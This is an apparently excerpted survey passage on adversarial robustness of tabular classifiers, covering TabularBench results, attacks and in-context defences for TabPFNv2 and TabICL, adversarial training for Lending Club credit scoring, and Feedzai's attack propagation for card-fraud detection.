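It is also hard to predict whether synthetic rows will help by examining them. Some models trained with WGAN's rows on LCLD failed, so the researchers compared those rows with ones from TableGAN and CTGAN. They found no obvious fault, and a classifier trained to tell WGAN's rows from TableGAN's did no better than chance. The failures may instead have come from the network used, TabNet, which also failed on LCLD after adversarial training without synthetic rows.

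### Stronger attacks and invalid records

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the attack, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, up to 100 gradient steps and up to 1,000 generations of search. On the URL dataset, the best TabTransformer, RLN and VIME models trained with synthetic rows remained more robust than the best trained without them. With a budget of 5, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with synthetic rows and fell to zero without them.

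The TabNet result is odd. If the fields are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 5 lets an attacker move 25 of the 63 fields from one end of their range to the other. That should usually change an accurate classifier's prediction, unless the classifier relies heavily on fixed fields. The network may be flagging too many records, or the attack may be missing changes that would work.

The benchmark also ran attacks that ignored the rules between fields. Undefended TabTransformer kept 69.5% accuracy on LCLD under these attacks, but only 7.9% under attacks that satisfied the rules. In AURORA's test on intrusion records, ignoring validity instead made the model look weaker. The results differ because AURORA's raw success rate included impossible records, whereas TabularBench counts every invalid record as a failed attack.

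### Models that classify from examples in their context

TabularBench covers networks trained on one dataset at a time. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables, and they can be used on a new task without changing their weights. For example, a lender supplies past loans and their outcomes as context, and the model classifies a new application by comparing it with those examples.

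Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAA on LCLD, URL and WIDS. The attacker knew the weights and the context but could alter only the record being classified. TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 9.0% on LCLD, from 97.1% to 25.2% on URL and from 70.7% to 30.8% on WIDS. TabICL did about as badly, and so did XGBoost, which fell to 10.3%, 16.3% and 35.7% respectively. The standard test uses 100 generations, but accuracy on URL more than halved between 50 and 200, so a longer search would lower the URL figures further.

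A real attacker may be able to download the model but not the lender's context. On LCLD, attacks made on a copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the context lowered the target model's accuracy to 46.0%, and attacks made on a copy with 10,000 other loans from the same data lowered it to 32.6%. Attacks made on VIME, an ordinary network trained on Lending Club data, lowered it to 9.9%, almost as far as a direct attack. Hiding the context therefore gives little protection against an attacker with enough similar data.

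The paper tests two defences. One is ordinary adversarial training of the weights. The other, adversarial in-context learning (AICL), leaves the weights alone and changes the examples:

$$\min_{\delta^*}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L\big(h(x+\delta\mid X+\delta^*,Y),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the records and labels in the context, and $\delta^*$ is the defender's change to those records. In practice, the method works like this:

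1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Treat one part as new records and the other four as context. Attack the original version of that part, with a budget of 0.3.
3. Put the altered records into the context in place of the originals, with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then reshuffle and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Attacking the original records each time keeps the changes from building up beyond the budget. The table shows robust accuracy under CAA, and its second column lists the attack the defender used to make the training records.

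| Model | Defence | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | Retrained weights, CAA | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | New context, CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | New context, CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | None | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL | Retrained weights, CAA | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL | New context, CAPGD | 20.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
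| TabICL | New context, CAA | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked much better than changing the weights, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered records only slightly. TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on LCLD fell from 68.1% to 67.5%, and the largest loss reported for the CAA version was about two points, for TabICL on WIDS. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on their context than on their weights for new tasks. The best results still came from adversarial training of ordinary networks, including 69.9% for TabTransformer on LCLD.

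Testing a defence only with gradient attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. TabPFNv2 with a context built from CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, was 94.7% accurate on URL when attacked with CAPGD alone. When the attack also included CAA's genetic search, accuracy fell to 25.9%, about the same as with no defence.

### When an attack makes defaulters easier to catch

A defence trained against one attack may also fail against another. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on almost 400,000 Lending Club loans and tested each against FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which pushes some values to their extremes. Altered records made up a fifth of the training records for each adversarially trained version. A further version mixed all four attacks.

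The table gives the share of defaulters that the transformer caught:

| Trained on | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean records | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| All four attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The FGSM-trained model caught 68.4% of defaulters who reported their data truthfully and 94.4% of those who used FGSM to falsify it. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the fields by a fixed amount, and the model learned to recognise the shift. Because the attack altered only defaulters' records, any record with the shift belonged to a defaulter.

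These applicants would have done better to change nothing. An attacker who knows about the training can submit an unaltered record, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 68.4%, not 94.4%. The gain from training on DeepFool is more believable. It raised the share of DeepFool users caught from 50.5% to 70.7%, slightly below the figure for honest defaulters, without rejecting more good borrowers.

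The attacks obeyed only some validity rules. They didn't change fixed fields, but could change income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance and use of revolving credit, the loan's purpose and the zip code. The gradient attacks didn't change categories, and the noise replaced one whole category with another. But related fields could change independently, so an attack could raise an applicant's income without lowering the debt-to-income ratio. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks don't fully capture what is feasible.

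The size of the changes is also doubtful. FGSM and PGD could move each field by a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data go up to 8.7 million, so unless the researchers' outlier filter removed the largest ones, an applicant could add about 870,000 to an average income of 74,000.

The data may also be too easy to classify. All three models had an AUC of about 0.90, whereas the best model in TabularBench reached 0.72 on its version of the Lending Club data. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions leak information that makes the prediction trivial. If that happened here, the models could rely on a leaked field that the gradient attacks never changed, and the mild damage from those attacks would be weak evidence about real credit scoring.

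### Following a change from the payment to the model's inputs

The model can also learn to detect attacks from internal inconsistencies in the altered training records. This is a particular risk in detecting card fraud, where many inputs are calculated from a customer's history. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) address it in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai.

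Suppose a card has nine earlier payments that average 50, and a thief makes a tenth payment of 900. To look less suspicious, the thief lowers it to 450.

| Field | Payment of 900 | Only the amount changed | Payment of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Total of ten payments | 1,350 | 1,350 | 900 |
| Amount divided by average | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The thief controls the amount, and the bank's software calculates the rest. If training changes only the amount, the model might receive a payment of 450 with totals calculated for a payment of 900. It can learn to detect that mismatch, but no real thief will produce it. Working backwards from altered model inputs to a payment doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation often isn't reversible and some altered inputs may not correspond to any possible payment.

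Melo and colleagues therefore carry each attack through the calculation during training:

1. Calculate the engineered fields from the raw payments.
2. Train small models to estimate how an attack would change the fields that summarise a customer's history, because recalculating them for every attempt is slow.
3. Train a first classifier on unaltered payments.
4. Search for the best attack on each of a selection of training payments, and update the classifier with the altered payments.
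5. Attack a separate validation set, and stop when performance on it no longer improves.

The repair operator in CAPGD does something similar when one field in a row is calculated from the others. It can't update a customer's average spending, because that depends on payments in other rows.

On real card payments, the method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack. These figures come from the paper's abstract, which doesn't name the performance measure. The method uses no generative model, but a defender who added synthetic payments would face the same problem, because a generator that produces one finished row at a time gives no payment history from which to recalculate the totals after an attack.
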